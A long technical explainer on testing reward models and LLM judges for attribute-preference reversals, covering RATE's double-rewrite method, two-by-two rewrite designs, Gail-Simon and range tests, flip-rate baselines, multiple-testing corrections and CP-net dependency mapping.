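One example concerns whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should hardly matter to a reward model. A review that began "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" scored 0.064 from the reward model ArmoRM. GPT-4o changed the first word to "Picture" and corrected the spelling, and the score rose to 0.096. A second rewrite restored "Imagine" but not the typos, and scored 0.095. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 0.032, about half of the original score. Comparing the two rewrites suggests a drop of 0.001.

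The choice between single-rewrite and double-rewrite comparisons can change the sign of a measured effect. Reber and colleagues report ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers that GPT-4o made longer or shorter and then changed back. In the single-rewrite comparison, the longer version scored higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 points on average. In the double-rewrite comparison, the longer version scored higher in five cases and the shorter in three, and the average difference fell to 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length.

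### Treated, untreated and all responses

RATE averages these differences over three groups of responses. The average over responses that originally had the attribute is the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), and the average over those that lacked it is the effect on the untreated (ATU). The effect over all responses (ATE) weights the two by group size. With n₁ responses that had the attribute and n₀ that lacked it,

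ATE = [n₁ / (n₀ + n₁)] × ATT + [n₀ / (n₀ + n₁)] × ATU

The ATT, ATU and ATE all measure the score with the attribute minus the score without it. They can still differ, because hedged answers may come from harder questions than unhedged ones. Opposite signs for the ATT and the ATU suggest a reversal, which the ATE can hide because it averages over both groups. The opposite signs don't identify the cause of the reversal, because hedged and unhedged answers may differ in many ways besides hedging.

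### The two assumptions

The theorem behind RATE divides a response's features into W, the target attribute; Z, the features the rewriter never changes, such as topic or language; and ξ, the features it may change, such as spelling or format. The theorem requires two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on whether it was told to add the attribute or remove it, so ξ has the same distribution after either rewrite. A rewriter that always corrects typos satisfies this assumption, but one that uses bullet points only when lengthening an answer violates it.

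The second is that the reward splits into two parts that add together:

R(x, W, Z, ξ) = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ)

If both assumptions hold, R₂, the part of the score that comes from spelling and format, has the same expected value after the first rewrite as after the second, so it cancels from the average difference. This leaves R₁(x, 1, Z) − R₁(x, 0, Z), where x is the prompt. Because the reward is additive, this equals the effect of changing the attribute in the original response and leaving its typos alone. For bounded rewards and independently sampled responses, Reber and colleagues prove that all three estimates are unbiased and that their typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses. They present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show that imperfect rewrites can in principle give a correct answer.

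### How RATE performed

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a case where they could predict the answer. As the reward model, they used a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model. Its score was meant to reflect how positive a film review was, so the true effect of length should have been close to zero. They drew eleven samples of 9,148 reviews each. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. The correlation between length and positivity rose across the samples until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of length's effect became large as the correlation grew, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

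A similar experiment measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores in eleven samples of about 5,150 responses from the HelpSteer dataset. Across the samples, helpful responses were increasingly likely to be complex. The naive estimate rose with this correlation. The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates both stayed nearly constant, though the double-rewrite estimate varied less.

RATE changed some conclusions about bias in existing reward models. The naive comparison had overstated how much FsfairX favored long responses. The developers of another model, OffsetBias, had tried to remove this bias and others. RATE indicated that they had succeeded but that their model now penalized complexity. Other researchers have since used RATE to build response pairs for a study of bias in reward models.

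The experiments with induced correlations test whether RATE ignores a misleading pattern in the data. The target effect was meant to stay the same across samples, so these experiments don't test whether RATE can recover an effect that changes sign.

### Which reversals can RATE detect?

The additivity assumption rules out only some reversals. R₁ can combine the prompt, the target attribute and the features in Z in any way, so the effect of hedging can still reverse with the topic, the language or the user's request. A tester can group the original responses by one of these features and calculate RATE separately in each group.

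Answers grouped by context usually differ in other ways too. If hedging raises scores for medical answers and lowers them for cooking answers, the cause might be the topic or the greater length of the medical answers. To find out which, the tester has to change the context as well as the attribute.

The assumption does rule out an interaction between the target attribute and anything that the rewriter changes. Suppose that hedging raises the score by 0.4 in answers full of typos and lowers it by 0.4 in tidy ones, and that the rewriter always corrects typos. Every comparison then takes place between tidy answers. RATE gives −0.4 for all of them, including those that were originally full of typos, and the reversal disappears. In general, if the first assumption holds but additivity fails, RATE estimates

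E[R(x, 1, Z, ξ′) − R(x, 0, Z, ξ′)]

where ξ′ stands for the spelling, format and other features that the rewriter tends to produce. This is the effect of the attribute in rewritten text, not in the original text.

How much this matters depends on what text the reward model will score. If it will score the outputs of a language model, which rarely contain typos, rewritten text may be closer to those outputs than a collection of forum posts. If it will score text written by people, the estimate could have the wrong sign.

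### Building a two-by-two set from rewrites

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a reward model's preference about hedging reverses between prose and bulleted lists. The obvious method produces four responses that have been rewritten different numbers of times. The tester starts with an unhedged answer in prose, then asks a language model to add a hedge to it and, separately, to turn the original into a list. Each of these versions has been rewritten once. The tester then has a hedge added to the list, so the hedged list has been rewritten twice.

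Suppose also that hedging lowers the score by 0.3 in both formats and that the format itself has no effect. Suppose too that the first rewrite of any answer adds 0.5 by tidying it, and that later rewrites add nothing. If the original answer scores 1.0, the results are as follows.

| | Unhedged | Hedged | Measured effect of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 1.0 (no rewrites) | 1.2 (one rewrite) | +0.2 |
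| List | 1.5 (one rewrite) | 1.2 (two rewrites) | −0.3 |

The rewriter created the reversal in the table. If every rewrite had added 0.5, the measured interaction would have been zero, which is correct, but both measured effects of hedging would have been +0.2.

Switching one attribute at a time cannot give both responses in a pair the same number of rewrites. Starting from unhedged prose, an odd number of switches always produces hedged prose, and an even number produces unhedged prose. RATE compares text rewritten once with text rewritten twice, and assumes that the other features have the same distribution after the second rewrite as after the first.

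A tester can avoid relying on this by writing all four responses from a common intermediate text. The following procedure is inferred from RATE's method, but Reber and colleagues did not test it.

1. A language model reduces the original answer to bare notes that state each of its claims once, without hedges or finished sentences.
2. Working from these notes, the same model writes four responses in four separate requests: unhedged prose, hedged prose, an unhedged list and a hedged list. The requests are identical except for the values of the two attributes, and all of them ask for the same claims and about the same length.

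All four responses have now been rewritten twice, so none is the original. If rewriting raises all four rewards by the same amount, the increase cancels from every simple effect and from the interaction, but changes that depend on which attribute values were requested do not cancel. If the rewriter leaves out explanations whenever it writes a list, the effects of hedging are measured in prose with explanations and lists without them. If it leaves them out only from the hedged list, the omission is counted as part of the effect of hedging in lists.

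A tester can change some attributes by replacing a word instead of rewriting the response. For the question about Australia's capital, a tester could have the model write a hedged and an unhedged answer from the notes, and then replace "Canberra" with "Sydney" in a copy of each, so that the correct and wrong versions differ only in the city. Replacement is safest when the answer contains no other claims about the city, because "Sydney, which was founded as the national capital" would add a second error.

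Even when the unintended changes average out over many sets, they won't cancel within each one. A response's incidental wording could change the sign of a small effect. The tester can reduce this noise by writing several versions of each response and averaging their scores before checking the sign.

The same sets can be used with an LLM judge that compares two responses. Reber and colleagues extend RATE to such judges by replacing the difference between two scores with the judge's verdict on the two rewritten responses. For a two-by-two set, the judge would compare the hedged and unhedged versions once in prose and once as lists.

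### Checking the responses

A rewriter sometimes fails to change the target attribute. Reber and colleagues print ten film reviews from the vowel experiment. GPT-4o failed to remove the opening vowel from two of them, and failed to replace it in one when reversing an earlier rewrite. Such failures usually pull the estimated effect towards zero. A program can check a first letter or a word count, but checking hedging or helpfulness requires a reader, or a separate language model, that doesn't know which version the rewriter was asked to produce.

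Checking for other changes is harder because there is no complete list of what might have changed. A tester can compare the four responses on length, number of list items, spelling and the claims they make. RATE also allows a broader check, which compares the scores of an original response and the rewrite of its rewrite. Both should have the same value of the target attribute, so a consistent difference in score must come from something else. Reber and colleagues found such a difference when they rewrote chatbot responses for sentiment. This check detects only changes that affect the score, and two changes that push the score in opposite directions could cancel out.

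Rewriting a response to change one attribute can remove information that a second rewrite can't restore. GPT-4o made one helpful summary of anxiety treatments unhelpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking." When asked to make this helpful again, without the prompt or the lost information, it replied by asking for more details. The original scored 0.164, the unhelpful version 0.047 and the supposedly helpful version 0.040. Writing all versions from the prompt and a full set of notes should prevent this loss.

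The edited text should also read naturally. In the same study, one chatbot reply asked a user, with no particular sentiment, whether they wanted to fold clothes so that they were "always the same size". After two rewrites, it asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". A reward model could give that sentence a low score because it is strange rather than because it is negative. Reber and colleagues avoided such cases by using only datasets where the attribute clearly applied.

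Discarding bad responses can introduce bias. Language models trained for safety are often reluctant to write unhelpful answers, so one cell of a two-by-two set may fail more often than the others, mostly on sensitive topics. Dropping the whole set, instead of only the failed response, keeps the four cells comparable. Reporting the failures for each cell shows readers which topics the remaining sets underrepresent.

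Human readers can check whether the responses differ in the attribute the tester intended. Telling a language model to make an answer "more helpful" may produce different changes from also asking it to add relevant information, and the experiment measures the effect of whichever changes the language model made. Readers who see the responses in random order, without the instructions, can say which of two is more hedged and whether anything else differs. For a required reversal, they can also say which response they prefer in each context. Reber and colleagues repeatedly revised their instructions after reading samples of the output. A tester who does the same should use a separate batch of responses and fix the instructions before seeing any scores. Otherwise, the tester could easily keep adjusting the wording until a reversal appeared.

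## Which statistical tests separate a reversal from noise?

Two estimates of an attribute's effect can have opposite signs even when the true effects have the same sign, because each estimate depends partly on the prompts and rewrites used. A reward model usually returns the same score each time it reads the same text, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the choice of test material. A tester might measure the effect of hedging on 50 prompts to draw a conclusion about thousands of others, and each hedged response is only one of many ways to hedge that answer. An LLM judge adds variation between runs, because it usually generates its verdict partly at random and may choose differently when given the same question again.

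### Counting prompts instead of responses

Suppose a tester scores 10 hedged and unhedged pairs for each of 50 prompts. The true effect of hedging varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.0, and rewriting the same answer in other words adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.8. If G is the number of prompts, m the number of pairs per prompt, and s_p and s_r the two standard deviations, the standard error of the average effect (its typical error) is

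SE = √(s_p² / G + s_r² / (G × m))

This gives a standard error of 0.146. Treating the 500 pairs as independent would give only 0.057, and an average effect of 0.15 would then appear to be 2.6 standard errors from zero instead of about one. Adding more rewrites of the same 50 prompts barely helps, because it shrinks only the second term and so can't bring the standard error below 0.141. Using 100 prompts with five pairs each requires the same number of scores and lowers the standard error to 0.106.

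Survey researchers have the same problem in conjoint experiments, which ask each respondent to make several choices between profiles (of job applicants, say) whose attributes are set at random. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, explain that treating these choices as independent generally understates the uncertainty. The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by respondent, which allows any dependence among one person's answers and assumes independence only between people. For a reward model, the tester clusters by prompt instead. If every prompt has the same number of pairs, the tester can average the pairs within each prompt and divide the standard deviation of the 50 averages by √50 to get the standard error.

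Resampling whole prompts, a form of the bootstrap, also works for statistics whose standard error has no simple formula. The tester draws 50 prompts at random with replacement, keeps every response to each one, recalculates the effects, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The standard deviation of an effect across the repetitions is its standard error. The tester should draw prompts from the same template together because, like rewrites of one answer, they are not independent.

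For a judge, the tester can collect several verdicts on each pair of responses, showing the pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position, and average them before applying either method. Repeated runs reduce only the judge's own randomness, so even a thousand runs on five prompts give little evidence about how the judge would behave on another prompt.

### Testing for an interaction and testing for a sign change

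The ordinary interaction test asks whether two simple effects differ. With estimates e₁ and e₂ and standard errors s₁ and s₂ from separate sets of prompts, it calculates

z = (e₁ − e₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

and reports an interaction at the 5% level if z is larger in size than 1.96. If the same prompts appear in both contexts, the two estimates are not independent, so the tester should calculate the interaction for each prompt and use the standard error of its average.

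Testing each effect for significance separately doesn't replace testing the difference between them. An effect can be significant in one context and not in another only because the second context had fewer prompts. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, a tutorial for medical researchers, warns against treating such a result as evidence of a difference and recommends testing the difference directly. It adds that these interaction tests usually have low power (a low chance of detecting a real difference), so researchers sometimes agree beforehand to use a 10% significance level.

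A significant interaction still leaves open whether the preference reverses. Gail and Simon (1985) developed a test for that question in clinical trials, where a treatment may help some patients and harm others. Their test adds up the squared standardized effects separately for the contexts with positive and negative estimates:

Q₊ = Σ (eᵢ / sᵢ)² over contexts where eᵢ > 0

Q₋ = Σ (eᵢ / sᵢ)² over contexts where eᵢ < 0

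Q = the smaller of Q₊ and Q₋

The test indicates a reversal if Q, the smaller of the two sums, exceeds a critical value. A single strong effect can't produce this result, because Q depends on the direction with weaker evidence.

The p-value is the highest probability of a Q at least this large when no reversal exists. For k contexts, SAS's *Gail-Simon Test for Qualitative Interactions*, part of the manual for a statistics program, gives it as

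p = Σ (from h = 1 to k − 1) P(χ²_h > Q) × B(h; k − 1, ½)

where χ²_h is a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom and B is the binomial probability of h heads in k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. (The manual swaps the labels Q₊ and Q₋, which doesn't affect Q.) For two contexts, only one term remains, and p is half the chi-square probability with one degree of freedom. Setting p to 5% gives a critical value of 2.71, the square of 1.645. A tester with two contexts therefore needs one effect at least 1.645 standard errors above zero and the other at least 1.645 below.

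The table shows the results of both tests for an effect of −0.6 in one context (standard error 0.15) paired with each of three possible effects in a second context (standard error 0.12 for each).

| Effect in second context | Interaction test, size of z | Q₊ | Q₋ | Q | Reversal shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 4.7 | 6.25 | 16 | 6.25 | yes (p = 0.006) |
| +0.1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 16 | 0.69 | no (p = 0.20) |
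| −0.3 | 1.6 | 0 | 22.25 | 0 | no |

The second row shows clearly that the reward model penalizes hedging less in the second context than in the first, but in the second context it may still penalize hedging slightly or not at all. A tester who ran only the interaction test would have had no reason to doubt that the preference reversed.

Requiring both effects to pass often makes a false alarm much rarer than 5%. If both true effects are zero, the test reports a reversal only 0.5% of the time. The critical value is set for a worse case, in which one effect is very large and the other is exactly zero. The large effect then always passes, and the other passes with the opposite sign by chance 5% of the time.

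### More than two contexts

The critical value has to rise with the number of contexts, because chance gives more of them the wrong sign. The formula gives 4.23 for three contexts, 5.43 for four and 10.99 for ten. These values assume that the estimates are independent, which fails if the same prompts appear in every context. With only two contexts, the test holds even if they share prompts, because it amounts to checking each effect separately.

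Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, reproduce one of Gail and Simon's examples, a trial with four groups of patients. When the effect was measured as the difference in the share of patients free of disease after three years, it was 2.07 standard errors above zero in one group and 1.65, 0.77 and 2.76 below zero in the others. The smaller sum of squares was 4.28, below the critical value of 5.43, so the test did not detect a reversal. When the effect was measured as the log ratio of the two treatments' failure rates, all four signs stayed the same, but the smaller sum rose to 6.52 and the test detected a reversal. Changing the measure can therefore change the test's result without changing the sign of any estimate. A tester who could report either score margins or win rates should choose one before seeing the results.

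Koti, in *Model-Free Tests for Hypotheses of No Quantitative and No Qualitative Interactions*, objects to using Gail and Simon's test on failure rates, because its derivation treats each standard error as a known constant, while the standard error of a failure rate depends on the effect being tested. Gail and Simon held that a good estimate of the standard error is enough in large samples. Koti disagrees and instead compares median survival times, using bootstrap standard errors and their critical values. A win rate's standard error also depends on the win rate itself. This matters little with hundreds of prompts and a win rate near 50%, but more with a few dozen prompts and a win rate near 100%.

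### The range test

*A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions* (Piantadosi and Gail, 1993) proposed an alternative that uses only the two most extreme contexts. This range test indicates a reversal if the largest standardized effect is above a critical value C and the smallest is below −C. With two contexts, C is 1.645 and the two tests are identical.

The critical value C for more contexts follows from the same worst case. If one true effect is very large and the other k − 1 are exactly zero, the chance that at least one of those k − 1 estimates falls more than C standard errors below zero is 1 − Φ(C)^(k − 1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this to 5% gives a C of about 2.12 for four contexts and 2.53 for ten. In Gail and Simon's example, the range test gives the same results as theirs. The largest positive effect is 2.07 standard errors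 on the first measure, just below 2.12, and 2.55 on the second, which is above it.

Piantadosi and Gail found that the range test has more power when the treatment harms only a few groups, and Gail and Simon's test has more power when it harms several. Suppose a reward model clearly prefers hedging in most of ten contexts. If it prefers answers without hedging in one context by 3 standard errors, the range test detects the reversal, but Gail and Simon's test misses it because the smaller sum of squares is only 9. If it prefers answers without hedging in four contexts by 1.7 standard errors each, the smaller sum is 11.6, which is large enough for Gail and Simon's test to detect the reversal. The range test misses it because the effect isn't large enough in any single context.

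This advice may hold only when the groups are similar in size. In *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles simulated trials at seven hospitals with yes-or-no outcomes. The two tests performed similarly when the hospitals had similar numbers of patients, but Gail and Simon's test generally did better when the numbers were very unequal, even if the treatment was harmful at only one hospital. A tester can usually avoid the problem by using the same number of prompts in every context.

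Gail and Simon's test and the range test both miss many real reversals. Boos and colleagues simulated six situations in which a treatment helped some groups and harmed others, with 100 patients per treatment divided among five or ten groups. When the benefits and harms were equally large, Gail and Simon's test detected the reversal in 76% of trials with five groups and 54% with ten, while the range test detected it in 82% and 58%. In the other four situations, where the harms were smaller than the benefits, neither test detected the reversal in more than 19% of trials. In one of these, the ordinary test found an interaction in 77% of trials, but Gail and Simon's test found the reversal in only 4%.

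Later methods are meant to recover some of this power. The review *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes Li and Chan's extension of the range test, which works through all the observed effects in steps instead of using only the two extremes. Kitsche and Hothorn test the ratio between effects, which is negative when the effects have opposite signs. Bayman and colleagues calculate the probability of a reversal with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a prior assumption that effects in different groups resemble each other. In their unbalanced simulations, this method had more power than either older test. But when two hospitals had a positive effect and the other five had no effect, it wrongly detected a reversal in up to 61% of trials. This is a serious weakness for testing reward models, because their scores may well not depend on an attribute in many contexts.

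### What a non-significant result means

Researchers often test for any interaction first and for a reversal only if they find one. Boos and colleagues warn that researchers who do this can find an interaction, miss the reversal because the second test lacks power, and wrongly conclude that the variation doesn't matter. In the second row of the table above, if the true effect in the second context is +0.1, a repeat of the experiment would detect the reversal only about 21% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about nine times as many prompts in that context.

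To show that a preference keeps its direction, a tester needs evidence of the direction of each effect. In the third row of the table, the effects are 4 and 2.5 standard errors below zero, so on average the model prefers unhedged answers in both contexts, even though the tests for a reversal and an interaction were both non-significant.

When one effect is close to zero, an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a margin m chosen beforehand, although no amount of data can prove that it is exactly zero. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, and concludes that the effect is negligible if the whole interval lies between −m and +m. For an estimated effect of +0.1 with a standard error of 0.12, the interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.30. This narrowly fits inside a margin of 0.3, so a tester who chose that margin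 can say that the model has no preference worth acting on in that context. With a margin of 0.2, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more prompts.

A margin can also make the test for a reversal stricter. The R function *bzGailSimon*, which runs Gail and Simon's test, takes a smallest meaningful difference as an input. For two contexts, a simple way to apply a margin is to subtract it from the size of each effect before dividing by the standard error. In the first row of the table, a margin of 0.1 leaves effects of −0.5 and +0.2, which are 3.3 and 1.67 standard errors from zero, so the data just support a reversal of at least 0.1 in each direction. A margin of 0.2 leaves the second effect less than one standard error from zero, so the data don't support a reversal of at least 0.2 in each direction.

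Bayman and colleagues show that a margin can change a conclusion substantially. In a trial of cooling patients during brain surgery, 69% of cooled men had a good outcome, compared with 57% of other men. Among women, the figures were 64% with cooling and 66% without. The interaction was significant (p = 0.03), but neither the range test nor Gail and Simon's test found a reversal. Their Bayesian model put the probability of some reversal at 64%, up from 16% before the data. When they counted only effects at least as large as the difference between 65% and 75% good outcomes, that probability fell to almost zero. Cooling was then about equally likely to have a meaningful benefit for men only or for neither sex.

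A preference that is present in one context and absent in another is harder to test for than a reversal, for two reasons that Hudson and Shojaie (2020) give in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*. A test built like Gail and Simon's can never detect such a pattern, because an estimate is practically never exactly zero. Declaring the preference absent wherever it isn't significant also fails, because this mistakes every weak preference that the experiment missed for no preference.

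Hudson and Shojaie instead test whether the larger effect is more than κ times the size of the smaller one, for a chosen κ above 1. Their statistic is the size of the larger effect minus κ times the size of the smaller, divided by the standard error of that difference. They also report the range of κ for which the test succeeds, so readers don't have to accept a single cutoff. For effects of −0.6 and +0.1 with the standard errors above, the test succeeds for any κ up to about 1.75. The data support the claim that the preference is at least 1.75 times as strong in the first context, although the estimates differ in size by a factor of six. The statistic ignores signs, so it has to be combined with a test for a reversal if the direction matters.

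### Flip rates need a baseline

All these tests concern average effects. Many evaluators report a simpler measure, the flip rate, which is the share of items on which the preferred response changes between two contexts. The flip rate can be high even if context has no effect.

Suppose the true effect of hedging is −0.3 for every item in both contexts, and incidental differences in wording add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each measured effect. A measured effect then has the wrong sign 27% of the time. An item appears to reverse when exactly one of its two measurements has the wrong sign, so noise alone would produce a 40% reversal rate.

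A tester can estimate the noise by measuring how often the preference changes sign when the context stays the same. Scoring the same text twice with a reward model gives identical scores, so the baseline would be zero. The tester instead needs a second, independently written pair for each item in the same context, or a paraphrase of the prompt that keeps its meaning. For a judge, identical repeats measure the flips caused by run-to-run variation, and paraphrases measure the flips caused by run-to-run variation and wording together. A judge that picks the hedged answer 70% of the time in every context will give opposite answers on 42% of questions asked twice. Taking the majority of five runs each time lowers this to 27%.

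People also answer inconsistently. Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025) simulated conjoint experiments in *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* and assumed, based on earlier research, that respondents pick the option they like less about 15% of the time. At that rate, someone with fixed preferences who was asked the same question twice would give conflicting answers about a quarter of the time.

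Subtracting the baseline from the flip rate shows that context matters but understates how many items truly reverse, because noise also hides real reversals. If b is the baseline, f is the flip rate between contexts, and real reversals are as strong as the other preferences, the share of true reversals is

(f − b) / (1 − 2b)

With a baseline of 40% and a flip rate of 46%, the difference is only 6 percentage points, but the estimated share of true reversals is 30%. This estimate is fragile. A flip rate of 48% would raise it to 40%, and the formula becomes useless as the baseline approaches 50%. Averaging several rewrites or runs per item lowers the baseline, which works better than correcting for it afterwards. The tester should also resample whole prompts to estimate the uncertainty in f − b, since the same prompts contribute to both rates.

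Shuffling the context labels gives another baseline. If context makes no difference, the pairs written for one context could equally have been written for the other. When each prompt has several pairs per context, the tester can randomly reassign them to the two contexts within that prompt, recalculate the flip rate from the averages, and repeat this many times to see what rates arise by chance. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of baseline to compare language models' choices with those of people in published conjoint experiments. It resampled the human data 2,000 times to estimate how far two human samples would differ by chance, and used a permutation test, which shuffles labels in this way, to judge whether the models differed from people by more than that.

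### Testing many attributes and contexts

A tester who checks 12 attributes in each of 10 pairs of contexts runs 120 tests. If no reversal exists, testing each at the 5% level could produce up to six false ones on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false reversal below 5%. Here, both effects would have to be at least 3.34 standard errors from zero instead of 1.645, so the tester would miss many real reversals.

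The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false results among those reported. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/120, and reports that result and all those before it. If the five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0006, 0.0010, 0.0015 and 0.0020, and no later one met its threshold, the tester would report all five under Benjamini-Hochberg but only the first under Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways, a condition that tests on the same prompts may not meet. Molitor and colleagues point to a variant, e-BH, that works under any dependence.

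Neither correction accounts for a tester picking contexts because their results looked interesting. Suppose a tester measures ten contexts, selects the two with the most extreme effects, and applies the two-context critical value. In the worst case, where one context has a large effect and the other nine have none, the tester will report a false reversal 37% of the time. The tester could instead use the critical value for ten contexts, or choose the two contexts using half the prompts and test them on the other half. Naming the contexts before seeing any scores avoids the problem and keeps the lower critical value. This is easy for a required reversal, because the tester can read in the prompt which preference should change.

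When the context is a quantity such as response length, there may be no natural pair of settings to compare. Researchers often plot an attribute's effect against the quantity and look for where the effect crosses zero, which amounts to running many tests at once. The software *interactionTest* (Esarey and Sumner, 2019) sets critical values for such plots that limit the share of findings that are false.

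### Methods from conjoint experiments

Testing one pair of attributes at a time also takes many comparisons as the number of attributes grows. In a conjoint experiment, every attribute varies at random in every comparison, so the same choices can be used to estimate all the effects. The standard measure is the average marginal component effect, the change in the probability that a profile is chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes. This average can hide a reversal. Hung and colleagues define a conditional version, which holds one or more of the other attributes, such as correctness, at given values and averages over the rest.

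Researchers usually estimate these effects by regression. If Y is 1 when a judge chooses a response and 0 otherwise, and H and C are 1 for hedged and correct responses and 0 for others, the regression is

Y = b₀ + b₁H + b₂C + b₃HC + error

The effect of hedging is b₁ for wrong answers and b₁ + b₃ for correct ones. Regression software automatically runs the ordinary interaction test, which tests b₃, but testing for a reversal requires comparing b₁ and b₁ + b₃ with zero separately. The standard error of b₁ + b₃ must account for the correlation between the estimates of b₁ and b₃, and all standard errors should be clustered by prompt.

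Wang and colleagues study contexts that are the same for both options in a comparison, as a prompt is for two responses. They simulated 2,000 respondents who each made eight choices, with 50 attribute values and five contexts, and compared methods for finding which of the 250 possible interactions were real. A finding with the wrong sign counted as false. Regression without a correction produced the most false findings and missed the fewest real interactions. The Bonferroni correction produced far fewer false findings but missed more real interactions. Adaptive shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero, fell between the two. So did their own method, which trains a neural network to predict choices and compares its predictions with and without each attribute value. When 95% of the interactions were zero, every method missed a larger share of the real ones.

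These results concern interactions, not reversals. A tester could use such a method to screen many attributes and contexts, then build two-by-two sets from new prompts to test whether the most promising candidates reverse.

### Checking results as they arrive

Judges' verdicts and human ratings cost money, so a tester may want to stop collecting them as soon as the answer is clear. But repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value and stopping when it drops below 0.05 makes false findings much more common. Molitor and colleagues simulated experiments in which no attribute had any effect, and tested one attribute after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. In about 35% of the simulations, the p-value fell below 0.05 at least once.

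They replace the p-value with a measure of evidence called an e-process. At whatever point the researcher stops, its expected value is at most 1 if the true effect is zero, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. For a single effect measured on G independent prompts, it is approximately

E = √(λ / (λ + G)) × [(1 + t² / (G − 1)) / (1 + (λ / (λ + G)) × t² / (G − 1))]^(G/2)

Here t is the estimated effect divided by its clustered standard error, and λ is a constant the tester sets beforehand to suit the expected number of prompts. With 200 prompts and λ at 25, E reaches 20 when the effect is about 3.1 standard errors from zero, compared with about 2 for a test performed only once. This higher threshold lets the tester check the results as often as desired. In the simulations with no effects, false findings stayed below 5%. For effects and sample sizes common in published conjoint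 experiments, the method often stopped early at least half the time and saved more than a quarter of the planned sample on average.

A tester looking for a reversal could track E for the effect in each context and stop once both E values have passed 20 and the effects have opposite signs. If one effect stays near zero, its E may never pass 20. Molitor and colleagues also describe stopping when the estimates reach a chosen precision, whatever their sign. This suits a test of independence better, because sampling continues until the interval around a small effect is narrow enough to compare with the equivalence margin. A tester who scores responses with a reward model rarely needs either rule, since scoring takes so little compute that the tester can fix the number of prompts at the start and analyze the results once.

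## How can dependences among many attributes be mapped?

Testing one attribute in two contexts shows whether the preference over that attribute reverses between them. Mapping every dependence takes many more comparisons. If there are n attributes with two values each, a tester can change any one of them while the others take any of 2^(n−1) combinations of values. This gives n × 2^(n−1) comparisons between responses that differ in a single attribute, which is 80 for five attributes and 5,120 for ten.

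Most of these comparisons are redundant if each preference depends on only a few other attributes. In a CP-net, the attributes that a preference depends on are called its parents, and each attribute's table needs one line for each combination of its parents' values. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, calculate that a network without cycles and with at most k parents per attribute has at most (n − k) × 2^k + 2^k − 1 lines. For ten attributes with up to two parents each, that is 35 lines. Boutilier and colleagues ask the user to name each attribute's parents, but a reward model can't name them, so the tester has to infer them from its scores.

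### Choosing which contexts to test

If an attribute has at most k parents, the tester needs only a set of contexts in which every group of k other attributes takes every combination of values. Alanazi and colleagues call this a universal set. It is a kind of fractional design, an experiment that tests a chosen subset of the possible combinations.

Suppose a tester studies hedging, correctness, length and format, and assumes that the preference over each attribute depends on at most two of the others. Four of the eight possible contexts are then enough to test hedging.

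| Context | Correctness | Length | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | brief | prose |
| 2 | correct | long | list |
| 3 | wrong | brief | list |
| 4 | wrong | long | prose |

The four tested contexts include every combination of values for any two of the three attributes. If the reward model prefers unhedged answers in all four, hedging has no parents and the tester can skip the remaining four contexts.

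With ten attributes, six contexts are enough for each one. The tester gives each of the nine other attributes its second value in three of contexts 2 to 6 and its first value in the rest, choosing a different set of three for each attribute. Any two of these sets overlap but differ, so every pair of these nine attributes takes all four combinations of values. Testing all ten attributes takes 60 comparisons, plus those needed to identify the parents.

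The design can fail if the assumed limit on parents is too low. With a limit of one parent, two contexts would be enough, one with every other attribute at its first value and one with every other attribute at its second. Someone who prefers a red shirt only when jacket and trousers match would choose red with an all-black outfit and with an all-white one. The tester would wrongly conclude that the preference over shirts doesn't depend on the other clothes. A tester can guard against this by using the finished map to predict randomly drawn comparisons. If the map were wrong about at least 5% of all comparisons, it would have less than a 5% chance of predicting all 59 of 59 random ones correctly.

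### A query algorithm, step by step

Alanazi and colleagues' algorithm finds the parents of one attribute at a time. For hedging, it works as follows.

1. Compare the hedged and unhedged versions in each context of the universal set.
2. If the same version wins every time, hedging has no parents, and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, take two contexts with opposite results. At least one of the attributes that differ between them must be a parent.
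4. Starting from one of these contexts, change half of the differing attributes to their values in the other, and compare the two versions again. If the preference flips, a parent is among the attributes just changed. If it doesn't, a parent is among the rest. Keep halving the candidates until only one is left.
5. Group the results from step 1 by the value of this parent. If any group still contains opposite results, repeat steps 3 to 5 within it, unless hedging already has the maximum number of parents.
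6. Fill in the preference table from the results.

Suppose the reward model prefers the unhedged version in contexts 1 and 2 and the hedged version in contexts 3 and 4. Contexts 1 and 3 differ in correctness and format. Changing only correctness in context 1 gives a wrong, brief answer in prose. If the model prefers the hedged version of this answer, correctness is a parent. The model's preference is then the same across the correct answers and the same across the wrong ones, so there are no other parents, and the search ends after five comparisons.

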